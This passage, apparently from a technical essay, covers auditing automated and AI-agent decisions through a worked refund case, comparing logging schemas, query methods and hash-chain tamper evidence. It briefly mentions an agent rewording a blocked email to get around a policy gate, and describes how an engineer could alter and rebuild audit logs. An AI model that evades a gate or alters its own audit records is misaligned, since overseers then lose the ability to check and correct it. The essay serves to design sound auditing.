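If all three match, the gate applied the right rule correctly. If the customer still thinks the rule is unfair, that is a reason to revise the policy rather than correct the ruling.

In R-204, the comparisons show that the violated rules failed for different reasons. Rule F failed because of a wrong input, the stale flag. Rule A failed correctly, since the refund was above €500 and nobody had approved it. Version 7 of the policy therefore required a refusal on 12 May, although the gate gave a bad reason for it. If the head of the refund desk reversed the ruling when she found the stale flag, she would pay out €1,800 without the approval that the policy demands. She should correct the flag, seek approval and have the gate rule again.

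In AWS's example with the $500 limit, the rule itself is wrong. The gate would correctly read the amount and apply its code, so only a comparison with the written requirement would reveal the problem.

An input can also be right when the gate reads it and wrong by the time the action takes effect. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit. The gate checks both requests against the total of 9 and allows both, so the team ends up at 11. Each ruling follows from its own recorded inputs, so a reviewer who re-derived the rulings one at a time would find nothing wrong. To find the fault, the reviewer needs to know when the gate read the total and when each transfer took effect.

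Peng and Wu's prototype prevents this by making sure that every permitted action is still justified immediately before it happens. The delay in R-204 came earlier, between the fraud team's system and the gate's copy. It produced a false ground for refusal, whereas Peng and Wu's example results in a wrongful permission.

### Records that lack a field

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers policies that a program can check against a record, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". The check can show that the system complied, that it violated the policy, or that the question is undecidable because the record lacks something the policy needs.

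Nian and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that a policy is undecidable if any field it requires is absent from every record that could have supplied it. They concede that this is "not a deep result", but it has a large practical consequence, because a field omitted from the schema is missing from every record. If the retailer's schema had no field for approvals, nobody could check rule A for any refund above €500, even with a million refund records.

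The proposition is stricter than the truth table. Its proof treats a policy as decidable only if every required field survives, which would make rule A undecidable even for a €300 refund. Under the truth table, that case can be decided without the approval field, and a policy that joins several constraints with "and" can be decided as soon as one of them is violated. The proposition holds if "required" covers only the fields that the particular case depends on. For a policy with several parts, an operator will learn more by testing each constraint separately.

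Nian and colleagues turn the idea into a measure, the structural policy decidability rate. For a set of policies Π and a record L, with ⊥ standing for undecidable, it is:

decidability rate = |{π ∈ Π : π(L) ≠ ⊥}| / |Π|

The rate is the share of policies for which the record gives a definite answer. If we treat the three refund rules as separate policies, the log line "refund refused, 12 May" scores 0 out of 3. A record of R-204 without an approval field scores 2 out of 3, and the complete record scores 3 out of 3. The rate gives every rule the same weight, so a record could score 2 out of 3 even if the unanswered rule is the one protecting the largest payments. It also counts answers without testing whether the recorded facts are true.

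The rate belongs to policy checkability, one of five dimensions that Nian and colleagues consider necessary for a sound audit.

| Dimension | Auditor's question |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context did it happen? |
| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the system complied? |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? |
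| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? |

Checking a policy depends on the dimensions above it in the table. A log may list every database query but omit what data each was meant to retrieve. It may show an email that an agent sent, but not that a gate blocked the first version, that the agent reworded it, and that a person approved the second. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working normally or getting around a rule. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of lifecycle coverage can't distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. The blank approval field has the same ambiguity.

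Their evidence that agent systems fall short is indirect. A scan of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, which they acknowledge do not measure auditability. The evidence on what software can record as each call happens is more useful. Aegis, a gate that some of the same researchers built, stored the arguments, output and policy decision for each call it intercepted. In their tests, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

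Reconstructing the facts later is much harder. The researchers hid statistical signals in the text that agents produced, to identify which agent wrote each passage after the logs were gone. The method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in the main tests, but less than 25% once the researchers had removed all the agents' identifiers. It could not show whether an agent had complied with a policy in either case.

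### Finding out what is still missing

A reviewer with an undecidable constraint needs to know which fact would settle it. Garg and colleagues wrote an algorithm for this called reduce. It takes a policy and a log, replaces every known fact with true or false, and returns whatever is left of the policy. Suppose the refund desk has corrected the flag but its records contain nothing about approvals:

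(true) and (false or manager approved) and (true) → manager approved

The desk then needs to look up only one fact. Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes, that the shortened policy gives the same answer as the original however the log grows, and that it contains only facts that the log leaves unknown. Much of the mathematics deals with rules about every message or every moment, which could otherwise make a program search forever. Cedar now has a similar feature, which keeps the unresolved parts of a policy and finishes evaluating them when the data arrive.

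More data will not always help. Garg and colleagues applied their method to HIPAA, the US health privacy rules. Under one clause, a hospital may send a patient's records to the police if it believes that the death was suspicious, and no log can establish that belief without human input. Other facts may not be known yet, such as whether someone will answer a request within 30 days, or may be stored on a different computer. The researchers estimated that, of the 84 clauses about disclosing health information, a program could settle 17 completely and at least 80% of the basic conditions in another 24. The other 43 depend more heavily on people. The published version, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), adds tests on simulated audit logs, in which the algorithm ran fast enough for practical use.

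The method assumes that a fact never changes once the log has it as true or false. Correcting the fraud flag from "open" to "closed" is consistent with this assumption if the record dates each fact and names its source. "The gate's copy was open on 12 May" and "the fraud team closed the flag on 10 May" both remain true. This is another reason for the refund desk to add the correction as a new entry and leave the old value in place.

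### The Brain API tests

Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, measured what a more detailed record adds. The Brain API prototype starts from a goal, considers several ways to achieve it, removes those that break a policy and selects one of the rest. It records the options, the reason for each rejection and the final choice. Chernov compared this record with the log of an admission controller, which accepts or rejects one proposal at a time.

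The policies came from the public library of Gatekeeper, an admission controller for Kubernetes, which runs software across many computers. The library includes sample cases and correct verdicts for its 49 policies, so Chernov could not tailor the answers to the prototype. Chernov then asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone.

| Question | Brain API record | Admission log |
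|---|---|---|
| Was the request admitted? | Yes | Yes |
| Which tool or service handled it? | Yes | No |
| What else did the system consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can someone re-derive the decision? | Yes | No |

Brain API's record answered six questions and Gatekeeper's answered two, but three of the questions favour a system that chooses among alternatives: which service handled the request, what else was considered and whether a compliant alternative existed. An admission controller such as Gatekeeper sees only one proposal, as does the refund gate. Without those three questions, the score is three to two. Both records give the reason for a rejection equally well, because Gatekeeper already reports why it refuses a request. An operator who only wants to know which constraint failed may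 therefore not need anything as elaborate as Brain API.

The remaining difference is re-derivation, which succeeded for all 10 decisions. Chernov took the recorded policy results as given and checked that the system had selected the highest-ranked option that passed. This confirms the final step but does not reapply the rules to the inputs, so a wrong policy result would go unnoticed. The equivalent check in R-204 would confirm that a violated constraint leads to a refusal, without checking the flag itself.

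Chernov found that the first version of Brain API could express only 3 of the 49 policies, because it could only compare one field with one value. Most real policies set a condition on every item in a collection, for example that all of a program's components must come from approved sources. Once Chernov added rules of this kind, coverage rose to 28 of 49. The other 21 needed features such as counting, addition or complex text matching. A retailer's rule of "no more than three refunds a month" would also need counting. When a gate's rule language cannot express a rule, the operator has to write it in some other form, and the gate may no longer be able to report which part of it failed.

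Brain API agreed with Gatekeeper's published verdicts on all 42 cases it could express, 19 acceptances and 23 refusals. The first run had agreed on only 37. All five errors involved exemptions, so Chernov extended the rule language to handle them and ran the same cases again. The perfect score shows that the revised language can represent these policies, but it is weak evidence about policies Chernov had not yet seen.

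A second test, on policies written in Cedar, went less well. Only 8 of 35 conditions fitted the rule language. Chernov also found that when no rule applied to a request, Brain API allowed it and Cedar refused it. Left uncorrected, this difference would have turned many of Cedar's refusals into permissions. After the correction, Brain API matched Cedar on 78 of 81 requests in one example and wrongly refused the other three.

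### Models with no explicit rule

A bank's credit model contains no rules like F, A and T. The only explicit constraint is that the estimated probability of repayment, p̂(x̃), must exceed the threshold τ. Suppose an applicant scores 0.58 and the threshold is 0.60. A record of both numbers shows that she failed the constraint and how narrowly. If the bank also kept the inputs and the model version, a reviewer can rerun the model to check the score. She can't learn from these numbers which of her circumstances lowered the score, whether 0.58 was a good estimate, or why the bank chose 0.60.

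Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, propose supplying some of the missing information through counterfactual explanations, which describe how the facts would have to differ for the model to give another result. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. A program can produce this explanation without anyone understanding the inside of the model, by searching for the smallest change to the inputs that gives the desired output.

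The minimal sets of changes for a policy gate are also counterfactuals, but they follow directly from its rules. With a learned model, somebody has to define "smallest". One option that Wachter and colleagues tried is the distance

d(x, x′) = Σₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)² / sₖ

where xₖ is the person's actual value for feature k, x′ₖ is the altered value, and sₖ is the standard deviation of that feature. Dividing by sₖ prevents the search from favouring features that happen to have small numbers.

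The choice of distance measure can change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a model to score law students from their grade average, entrance exam result and race. For one student with a below-average score, they calculated which changes to these inputs would raise the score to the average.

| Measure of distance | Grade average | Exam result |
|---|---|---|
| The student's actual values | 2.4 | 28.5 |
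| Squared differences | 4.8 | 29.4 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for spread | 2.6 | 35.7 |
| Absolute differences, adjusted for spread | 2.4 | 35.8 |

The student seems to need far better grades under the first distance measure, but a better exam result under the other two. For other students, the first measure produced impossible grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. An operator that records a counterfactual should therefore also record how it measured distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, since the nearest one may involve something they cannot change.

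All three counterfactuals for this student also changed her race from black to white, which showed that the model's score depended on race. Evidence like that could support a serious challenge. Counterfactuals can also help people find errors in their data. If an applicant earns £46,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough, she knows that the bank has the wrong income on file.

A counterfactual cannot show that a decision complied with the operator's rules. Aler Tubella and colleagues make this criticism of explanations in general and suggest putting checkable constraints around the model. For Lufthansa's pricing algorithm, one constraint could require cheaper tiers to sell out before more expensive ones go on sale. Another could require a tier's price to stay within 30% of its average for the same route and day over the previous five years. A record could then show which constraints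 a price had violated, even if nobody could explain how the algorithm arrived at it. To reduce computation, they would allow an operator to check only contested decisions. They expect the approach to work best where the regulations are clear and depend little on events outside the system.

### Whether naming the rule helps people to cheat

Companies often resist disclosing how their systems decide, and one reason Wachter and colleagues list is the fear that people will game the system. For example, a customer who learns about the refund policy's €500 limit could request her €1,800 as three refunds of €500 and one of €300. Each would meet rule A without a manager's approval.

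This argument is about what to tell customers, and it gives the retailer no reason to leave the failed rule out of the record. Staff need that information to correct the flag, whoever else sees it. The retailer can give the customer a shorter view of the same record, as Shi and DiFranzo suggest for other details.

How much a customer could exploit depends on the constraint. She can't close a fraud flag or change a delivery date, and a manager's approval is what rule A is meant to secure. She controls only the amount. Keeping the limit secret would offer little protection, because a few requests for different amounts would reveal it. The retailer would do better to limit the total refunded on an order, so that splitting the refund gains nothing even if every customer knows the rule. Peng and Wu draw the same distinction between a cap on each transfer, which applies only to the current request,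 and a budget that includes past spending. The gate would need to update the total between requests, or four simultaneous refunds could each pass before any was added to it.

Secrecy is easier to justify in fraud detection. If the retailer revealed which pattern of purchases triggers a flag, fraudsters could avoid it. The retailer can tell a customer that a fraud flag blocked her refund, and how to challenge the flag, without describing the pattern. Learned models pose a similar problem when a counterfactual identifies something an applicant can easily change without becoming more likely to repay.

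Wachter and colleagues' experiments concern how to generate counterfactuals and do not measure how often people would misuse them. The harm from withholding the reason is easier to see. The customer in R-204 might have an email from the fraud team confirming that it had cleared her, and not know that the email was relevant.

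## Linking and querying records from several systems

The fraud team's decision to clear the customer and the gate's decision to refuse her refund are recorded in different systems, with no link between them. The rest of R-204 is just as scattered. If the retailer uses ordinary tools, a reviewer would have to look in at least five places.

| System | What it holds about R-204 | How it labels the entry |
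|---|---|---|
| Model log | The prompt, the stated reasoning and the proposed refund | Conversation number |
| Policy gate | The rule, the inputs and the refusal | Record number |
| Monitoring tool | The timing of each call, and whether the job that copies the fraud flag ran | Trace number |
| Approval system | Nothing, because no manager approved the refund | Order number |
| Fraud team's system | The flag, closed on 10 May | Customer number |

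*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes the fragmented trace problem. Machine-learning tools log what a model did, policy engines log which rules ran, and monitoring tools log how the software performed. Governance rules list what to record but do not specify a format, and nothing requires these layers to share an identifier. The R-204 record combines several of the pieces, but only those that had reached the gate.

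The records needed to explain a decision can also expire at different times. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a fraud check in which a model gives a payment a risk score of 0.72 and a rule sends anything above 0.75 to a person. The payment goes through and turns out to be fraudulent. To find out why it went through, a reviewer needs both the score and the threshold, but separate subsystems may log them in different schemas and keep them for different periods. If the model's log expires first, the reviewer can see that the rule passed the payment but not how close the score was to the threshold.

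### Joining the pieces

The simplest remedy is for every system to store a shared identifier with its own entry. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) uses one to connect the evidence, the AI agents' arguments, the reviewer's edits and the final decision, so a single database query can return them all. The paper illustrates the design with two cases about heating and cooling equipment but does not measure how often such a query misses a record.

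Each system has to pass the identifier on with the work. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft posted at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, proposes that each participant write its own records and pass on some audit context whenever it calls another system. For the refund, the agent would send its identifier to the gate with the €1,800 proposal, and the gate would store the identifier.

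Everyone also has to read the identifier in the same way. In *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, developers of Drupal, a system for running websites, report that their software put conversation numbers into tags with custom prefixes, so every dashboard needed its own code to interpret them. A later update added another prefix that none of the existing tools could read, so they couldn't use the numbers in the logs to group the entries.

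A shared identifier groups the entries, and parent links put them in order by connecting each later record to an earlier one. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which a record's parent is just the previous record in the same session, whether or not it influenced what followed. Other fields link a tool's response to the call that produced it, and a completed action to the record that authorised it. Sessions cannot branch, so an agent that does two things at once needs a separate session for each, and the original session must refer to the new ones.

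Records also need a schema version because field names change. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes naming rules for generative AI. Its release 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to the database company Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* advises tools that follow release 1.36 or earlier not to switch by default. Two programs at the same retailer could therefore use different names on the same day, and a search for one name would miss records that use the other. If every record has a version number, the retailer can write a query that handles both.

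A version number is less useful if nobody kept the definitions it refers to. Akhtar and Freeman note that the label DISCH can mean the discharge side of a mixing box on one air handler and a point after the coil on another. They propose a versioned glossary and want each decision's record to include the version that applied, as the R-204 record does for the refund policy.

Systems sometimes identify a piece of data by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. This works only if they write the data in exactly the same way. The following two lines describe the same refund, but they have different hashes because the fields are in a different order:

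```
{"amount_eur":1800,"order":"84417"}
{"order":"84417","amount_eur":1800}
```

A fixed serialisation prevents this by prescribing one order, one way to write numbers and no optional spaces. Sharif requires a published standard, RFC 8785, mainly so that people can check the hash chain that protects the log. The serialisation also lets the retailer match the arguments in the agent's log to those in the gate's log, but not if the agent recorded 1,800 euros and the gate recorded 180,000 cents.

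### The Decision Event Schema

Solozobov published the Decision Event Schema (DES) in April 2026 to address fragmentation. It puts information from all four layers into one JSON record per decision. The record has six groups of fields, and Solozobov pairs each with a way records tend to get worse over time.

| Field group | Main contents | Decay that it should resist |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | Inputs, their sources and versions | The logged context no longer matches the real inputs |
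| Decision logic | Rules, model, policy version, output | The description of the logic falls behind the live system |
| Decision boundary | Earlier decisions, later users, agreements between systems | The trace covers less as connections multiply |
| Quality indicators | Confidence, age and completeness of data, risk level | Staff neglect the measures under pressure |
| Human override | Who changed the result, from what, to what, and why | Overrides become so routine that reviewers stop noticing them |
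| Temporal metadata | Time, sequence number, hashes | The outcome arrives long after the decision |

The decision boundary group is the most useful for R-204. It covers the agreement between two systems about data quality and delays, and what should happen if one of them fails. The retailer could use it to record how often the gate should refresh its copy of the fraud flag. A reviewer could then compare that schedule with the last reading on 9 May without searching for the installation documents.

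Solozobov regards this group as the schema's original contribution, having found no source that proposed it as a separate requirement. Part of the idea appears in another format in the same survey, designed for military systems that chain several algorithms together. That format links each piece of data to the data it came from, but it works only if all the algorithms share one message system.

Pairing the fields with types of decay gives a reason to include them but doesn't show that they work. A timestamp helps people connect it to an outcome later, but it doesn't make the outcome arrive sooner. Staff can fill in an override reason as carelessly as any other form. Solozobov concedes that the schema's fields would gradually stop matching practice, as other documentation does.

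Solozobov surveyed more than 25 formats and found none that bridged all four layers. The paper describes eight of them in detail and compares DES with the decision log of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine. DES has all eleven of the capabilities listed, and OPA has three. But Solozobov chose the capabilities, and one of them, the mapping to types of decay, is specific to this approach. The comparison shows what DES adds to OPA, but not that a reviewer would resolve more complaints with DES.

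The rest of the evaluation is also analytical. Solozobov used published speeds for other logging systems to estimate how fast DES could run, and plans to measure an actual implementation but has not yet done so. The paper does not show the schema being used to investigate a decision.

DES always requires only ten fields, including an identifier, the output, the time and whether a person overrode the result. The inputs and the policy version are not always required, because they belong to the more detailed records that an operator may reserve for riskier decisions. A valid DES record of R-204 could therefore leave out both the fraud flag and rule F.

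In the later paper, Solozobov assesses how much of the schema different kinds of system can fill. A rule engine can fully supply five of the six groups, but an AI agent can fully supply none because its decisions are spread over many steps and services. These scores are again Solozobov's own, and they seem too low for R-204, where the agent proposed the refund but a rule-based gate made the decision. The gate can document that decision well even if the record of how the agent reached its proposal remains incomplete.

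### What the other formats record

PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, is a general model for describing where things came from. It has entities (such as a document or a data value), activities that use or produce them, and agents (the people or programs responsible). PROV can express the connection a reviewer of R-204 needs: the gate's ruling used the stored flag, and the copying job generated that flag from the one in the fraud team's system.

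Solozobov points out that PROV has no specific way to express why someone acted, and no dedicated record for overrides or the quality of a decision. An operator can still use PROV's general terms to record some of this. Akhtar and Freeman, for example, treat reviews and edits as activities and the reviewer as the responsible agent, although their software doesn't store its records in a PROV format. But this flexibility means two operators may describe the same override differently, and a query written for one operator's records would fail on the other's.

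OpenTelemetry records spans, each of which covers one timed operation. The spans from one request share a trace number, and each can name its parent span. A reader can easily see that the agent called a model and then the gate, and how long each call took. According to Solozobov, the format does not capture the reasons for a decision or the alternatives. Its rules for generative AI are also unfinished. Wang (2026), who writes for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

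An OPA decision log comes closest to the record of the gate's ruling. It has the policy and its version, the input and the result. If the gate ran on OPA, the log would show that the flag was "open" on 12 May. It would show the date of the last reading only if the retailer had sent that date to OPA. The log has no fields for the model behind the proposal or for a manager's later override.

Three proposals at the IETF deal with AI systems more directly. All three started as Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. None is a finished standard.

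Sharif's Agent Audit Trail is the most concrete of these proposals. It requires twelve fields in every record, including the agent's identity and version, the session, the type of action, the outcome and whether the record was written before or after the action. The model's identity and the policy reference are optional. For privacy, the log may contain only hashes of inputs and outputs, and an operator who needs the originals must keep them in another system under the same record number. In R-204, the log alone would not show the value of the flag, so the reviewer would depend on that second system. Sharif's draft is an individual proposal, and its second version, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027.

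*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers how an agent proves its identity and obtains permission to act. Its July draft includes a minimum list of what to log: the agent, the person or system it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision, the time, and an identifier for linking related events. The list also includes any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access with its cause. Kasselman and colleagues want operators to be able to reconstruct a whole task across several services, but their minimum list has no policy version, model version or general record of inputs. WIMSE, the IETF's working group on the identity of software services, has adopted the draft and replaced it with a working-group version called AIMS.

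*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes an overall architecture for trustworthy records. VAP sets out broad requirements, such as identifying the system that acted and the data behind its decision, but specifies no file format. It leaves the fields to separate profiles for finance, medicine and other sectors, and it leaves a common way to identify the governing policy to future work. A retailer could not build the R-204 record from VAP alone. The July 2026 version is an informational draft that expires on 22 January 2027.

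| Format | Inputs | Policy version | Model version | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROV | Yes, as entities | If the operator adds it | If the operator adds it | Relations between data, activities and agents |
| OpenTelemetry | Partly | If the operator adds it | Requested model | Trace and parent span |
| OPA log | Yes | Yes | No | Decision number |
| Agent Audit Trail | Hashes only | Optional policy reference | Optional | Session and previous record |
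| AIMS, July draft | Risk assessment only | No | No | Request or transaction number |
| VAP | Left to profiles | Future work | Left to profiles | Left to profiles |

The retailer would do best to keep its own decision record, with the flag and the time it was last read, and add the OpenTelemetry trace ID. The reviewer could then see the full ruling and find the surrounding calls, and this approach doesn't depend on what happens to any draft.

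### Everything that led to R-204

Once the records are in a database, an operator can ask about a single decision or about thousands. The examples below assume that the retailer has loaded its records under consistent field names. If it stores them as a graph, with a link from each record to whatever it depended on, this query retrieves the background to R-204:

```
MATCH (r {id: 'R-204'})-[:DEPENDS_ON*]->(earlier)
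RETURN earlier
```

The asterisk makes the database follow the links for any number of steps. The query should return the proposal, the prompt, the policy version and the stored flag, and then the job that copied the flag.

A search by session number would miss that job. The job last updated the flag on 9 May, three days before the agent proposed the refund, so it belongs to a different session. To find the job, the retailer needs a link that follows the data, like the relations in PROV. Each time the job copies the flag, it should give the copy an identifier, and the gate should record which copy it used.

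Even a perfect set of links would not lead to the fraud team's decision on 10 May, because that decision had no effect on the refusal, although it should have. The reviewer also has to search by customer number for anything the gate should have received but didn't.

Many graph databases can't store a link to a missing record, so a program that loads the records may drop the link without warning. The program should create a placeholder instead, so that the reviewer can see that a record is missing.

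### Refusals that used an old flag

If one stale flag blocked a refund, others may have done so too. The head of the refund desk can look for them with SQL, the usual language for querying databases:

```sql
SELECT d.id
FROM decisions d
JOIN inputs i ON i.decision_id = d.id
WHERE d.policy = 'refund' AND d.version = 7
  AND d.clause = 'F' AND d.ruling = 'refuse'
  AND i.name = 'fraud_flag'
  AND d.decided_at - i.last_read_at > INTERVAL '24 hours';
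```

The query finds refusals under rule F in which the gate's copy of the flag was more than 24 hours old. R-204 qualifies because the copy was just over 80 hours old.

To find mistaken refusals, the desk must compare each refusal with the fraud team's history and check whether the flag was open when the gate refused the customer. The age of the gate's copy is not enough to tell. A flag copied three days ago may still be open in the fraud team's system, in which case the refusal was correct, and a recent copy may be wrong because the fraud team cleared the customer ten minutes after it was made. The copy's age is a better guide to whether the copying job is working.

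The results will omit some mistaken refusals. If a record has no time for the last reading, SQL cannot determine whether the copy was older than 24 hours, so it leaves the record out. The person who runs the query sees only a shorter list, so she should count the records with no reading time separately. A DES record would create a different problem, because its freshness measure gives the age of the oldest input without identifying that input.

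The search also depends on a fixed code for the rule. If staff or programs had recorded their reasons as free text, the log might contain "fraud flag open", "FF still on" and "customer under review", and no simple search would find all three. Sharif's draft suggests nine refusal codes, but none covers a customer's fraud flag. Its code for a stale timestamp refers to the age of the request, not the age of the data behind the ruling. The retailer could define its own code under the draft, but would then have to make sure that every gate used it.

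### Payments without an earlier approval

To find refunds above €500 that broke rule A, the retailer should start with the payment system's records, because a payment that bypassed the gate would not appear in the gate's log.

```sql
SELECT p.id
FROM payments p
WHERE p.type = 'refund' AND p.amount_eur > 500
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM approvals a
    WHERE a.proposal_id = p.proposal_id
      AND a.approved_at < p.paid_at
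  );
```

The query matches approvals to proposals rather than orders, because approval for a €600 refund could otherwise appear to cover a later €1,800 refund on the same order. Missing data have the opposite effect here from the one they have in the search for old flags. If an approval record has lost its proposal number, the query lists the payment as unapproved, and a manager who followed the rule comes under suspicion. Each result therefore needs investigation before it can be called a violation.

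Clock differences can also cause errors, because the two times come from different systems. Suppose a manager approves a refund at 14:00 and the payment follows at 14:01. If the approval system's clock is two minutes fast, it records the approval at 14:02, and the payment seems to have come first. If the clock is two minutes slow, it records an approval given at 14:02, after the payment, as 14:00, and the query misses a real violation.

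Sharif recommends synchronising clocks, watching for drift and comparing times with those from outside systems. The draft also requires times to run forwards within a session, but this doesn't establish the order of events in two sessions on different machines. A direct link between records is more reliable than comparing times. If the payment system must store the approval number before it releases the money, the reviewer can see which approval it relied on. The draft recommends but does not require a similar field that links a completed action to its authorisation.

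### Decisions that used a particular model version

An operator may learn that one version of a model was faulty and need to find everyone it affected. The decision record and the model's log have to share an identifier, in this case the trace number:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT d.id
FROM decisions d
JOIN model_calls m ON m.trace_id = d.trace_id
WHERE m.model_version = 'supplier-model-2026-03-02';
```

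The version field often doesn't identify the exact model version that answered. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming each span after the operation and the model the application requested. The requested name may be only a product name, so the retailer should also store the dated version that answered, if the supplier provides it.

Sampling can break more links between records. To save money, a company may set its monitoring tools to keep only some traces. If the model log and the decision log each keep a random 10% independently, both records remain for only about 1% of decisions (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so the query would find about 500 out of 50,000. If both systems choose traces by applying the same rule to the trace number, they keep the same 10% and the query finds about 5,000.

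Neither result is good enough if the retailer has to contact the people affected, because it can use a random sample to estimate how many there were but not to identify them all. The retailer should therefore exempt decision records from sampling and store the model version in each one, as the R-204 record does. Monitoring tools can then discard timing data without affecting the list of people to contact.

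Finally, the result may include decisions that the model had little effect on. The retailer's agent might use one model to propose refunds and another to write emails, with calls to both in the same trace. If the faulty version only wrote the emails, the refund decisions may be unaffected. The log of model calls should record the purpose of each call so that the operator can narrow the search.

### Questions in plain words

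Most people who handle complaints don't write SQL. A language model can translate a question such as "Which refusals used an old flag?" into a query, but the query needs a definition of "old". It could mean that the copy of the flag was more than 24 hours old, or that it no longer matched the fraud team's system. R-204 fits both definitions, so a staff member who checked the answer against only that case would not notice if the query used the wrong one.

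The program should therefore show its interpretation in ordinary language next to the results, for example "copies more than 24 hours old when the gate used them". It should also report how many records it left out because a field was empty. Someone who knows the database can inspect the SQL. If the model instead reads a batch of logs and writes an answer directly, there is no query to inspect, and staff must check the answer against the records.

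Translating linked records into plain language can help customers. Solozobov cites Huynh and colleagues, who used PROV to generate plain-language explanations of automated decisions. A program could turn the links in R-204 into "The gate refused the refund because its copy of your fraud flag, last updated on 9 May, was open." Each part of that sentence comes from a recorded value, so the refund desk can check the explanation against the records before sending it.

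Before relying on a question-answering tool, an operator can test it with questions about a small set of invented records, where the correct answers are already known. The set should include the awkward cases: an old flag that was still right, a recent one that was wrong, a missing reading time, and an approval from a system whose clock runs fast. The operator should repeat the test whenever the schema or the language model changes, because renaming a field can make a query that used to work return nothing.

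## Protecting records against later alteration

The queries about R-204 are only as reliable as the records they search. Suppose the engineer who looks after the flag-copying job hears about the complaint and changes the time of the last reading in the database from 9 May to the morning of 12 May. The refund desk would think that the gate had read a current flag, and would blame the fraud team. An ordinary database accepts the change and may keep no record of it. A clean-up script could do the same damage by accident.

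A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was written. Cryptography can make an edit visible to anyone who checks, though it can't stop an engineer from editing a database he controls. If a hash is only stored beside each record, the engineer can alter a record and compute a new hash to match. The remedy is to make each hash depend on the earlier records and to store some of the hashes where he can't reach them.

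### The hash chain

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, a design for controlling and logging agents' tool calls, uses the standard formula for a hash chain:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous record, and ‖ joins the two. H is a hash function, usually SHA-256, which turns any input into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The first record has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value h₀, such as a row of zeros. Haber and Stornetta used such links in 1991 to make digital documents hard to backdate.

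Suppose the log contains three records and the engineer edits the second. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Record | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| r₁: R-203 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| r₂: R-204, last reading changed to 12 May | a94b | 52d0 |
| r₃: R-205 | 0e67 | b318 |

A checker starts from h₀ and recalculates each hash in order. R-203 matches, but R-204 gives 52d0 where the log has a94b. The engineer could replace a94b with 52d0, but then R-205 would no longer match, because its stored hash depends on a94b. He would have to replace every later hash too. Deleting R-204 or swapping it with R-205 breaks the chain in the same way.

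The end of the log is more exposed, because if the engineer deletes the last fifty records, the remaining records still form a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a security design for agents that work across organisations, reports this result from a short test. The check caught altered entries and forged signatures but missed entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Negi and Beshane (2026), in *PerceptFence*, acknowledge the same gap in the log of their privacy filter for AI assistants that watch a shared screen.

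### Rebuilding the chain, and how a checkpoint stops it

A program can replace every later hash quickly. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) measured less than 15 microseconds (millionths of a second) for each update to a hash chain. At that speed, the engineer could rebuild a million links in under 15 seconds. The formula contains no secret, so the new chain would pass every check.

Several designers of agent logs admit that a privileged user could rewrite their records. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records what agents do on a personal computer. PunkGo does not defend against someone with full administrator rights who stops the program, edits its storage and rebuilds the hashes. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) notes that a privileged user's rewrite of the whole audit database can be detected only if the latest hash is also kept outside the system.

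A checkpoint is a hash that commits to the whole log at one moment, and the operator gives it to a party it does not control. In a hash chain, the latest hash can serve as the checkpoint, together with the number of records. Suppose that on the evening of 12 May the retailer sends its outside auditor "3 records, 0e67". On 1 June the engineer edits R-204 and rebuilds the chain, whose third hash is now b318. When the auditor recalculates the chain, the third hash no longer matches the checkpoint, so the auditor can tell that the log was changed. To avoid detection, the engineer would need a different version of R-204 that still led to 0e67, and with full-length hashes he has no practical way to find one.

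The auditor learns that something changed at or before the third record, but not what the original contained, because nobody can recover a record from its hash. The retailer also needs a copy of the records on a machine that the engineer can't edit. Without that copy, the retailer could show that somebody had tampered with the log but still be unable to settle the customer's complaint.

### Merkle trees

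A chain is awkward for checking a single record. If the checkpoint came a million records after R-204, the auditor would have to recalculate a million links. With the formula above, the auditor would also need the text of all those later records, including those about other customers.

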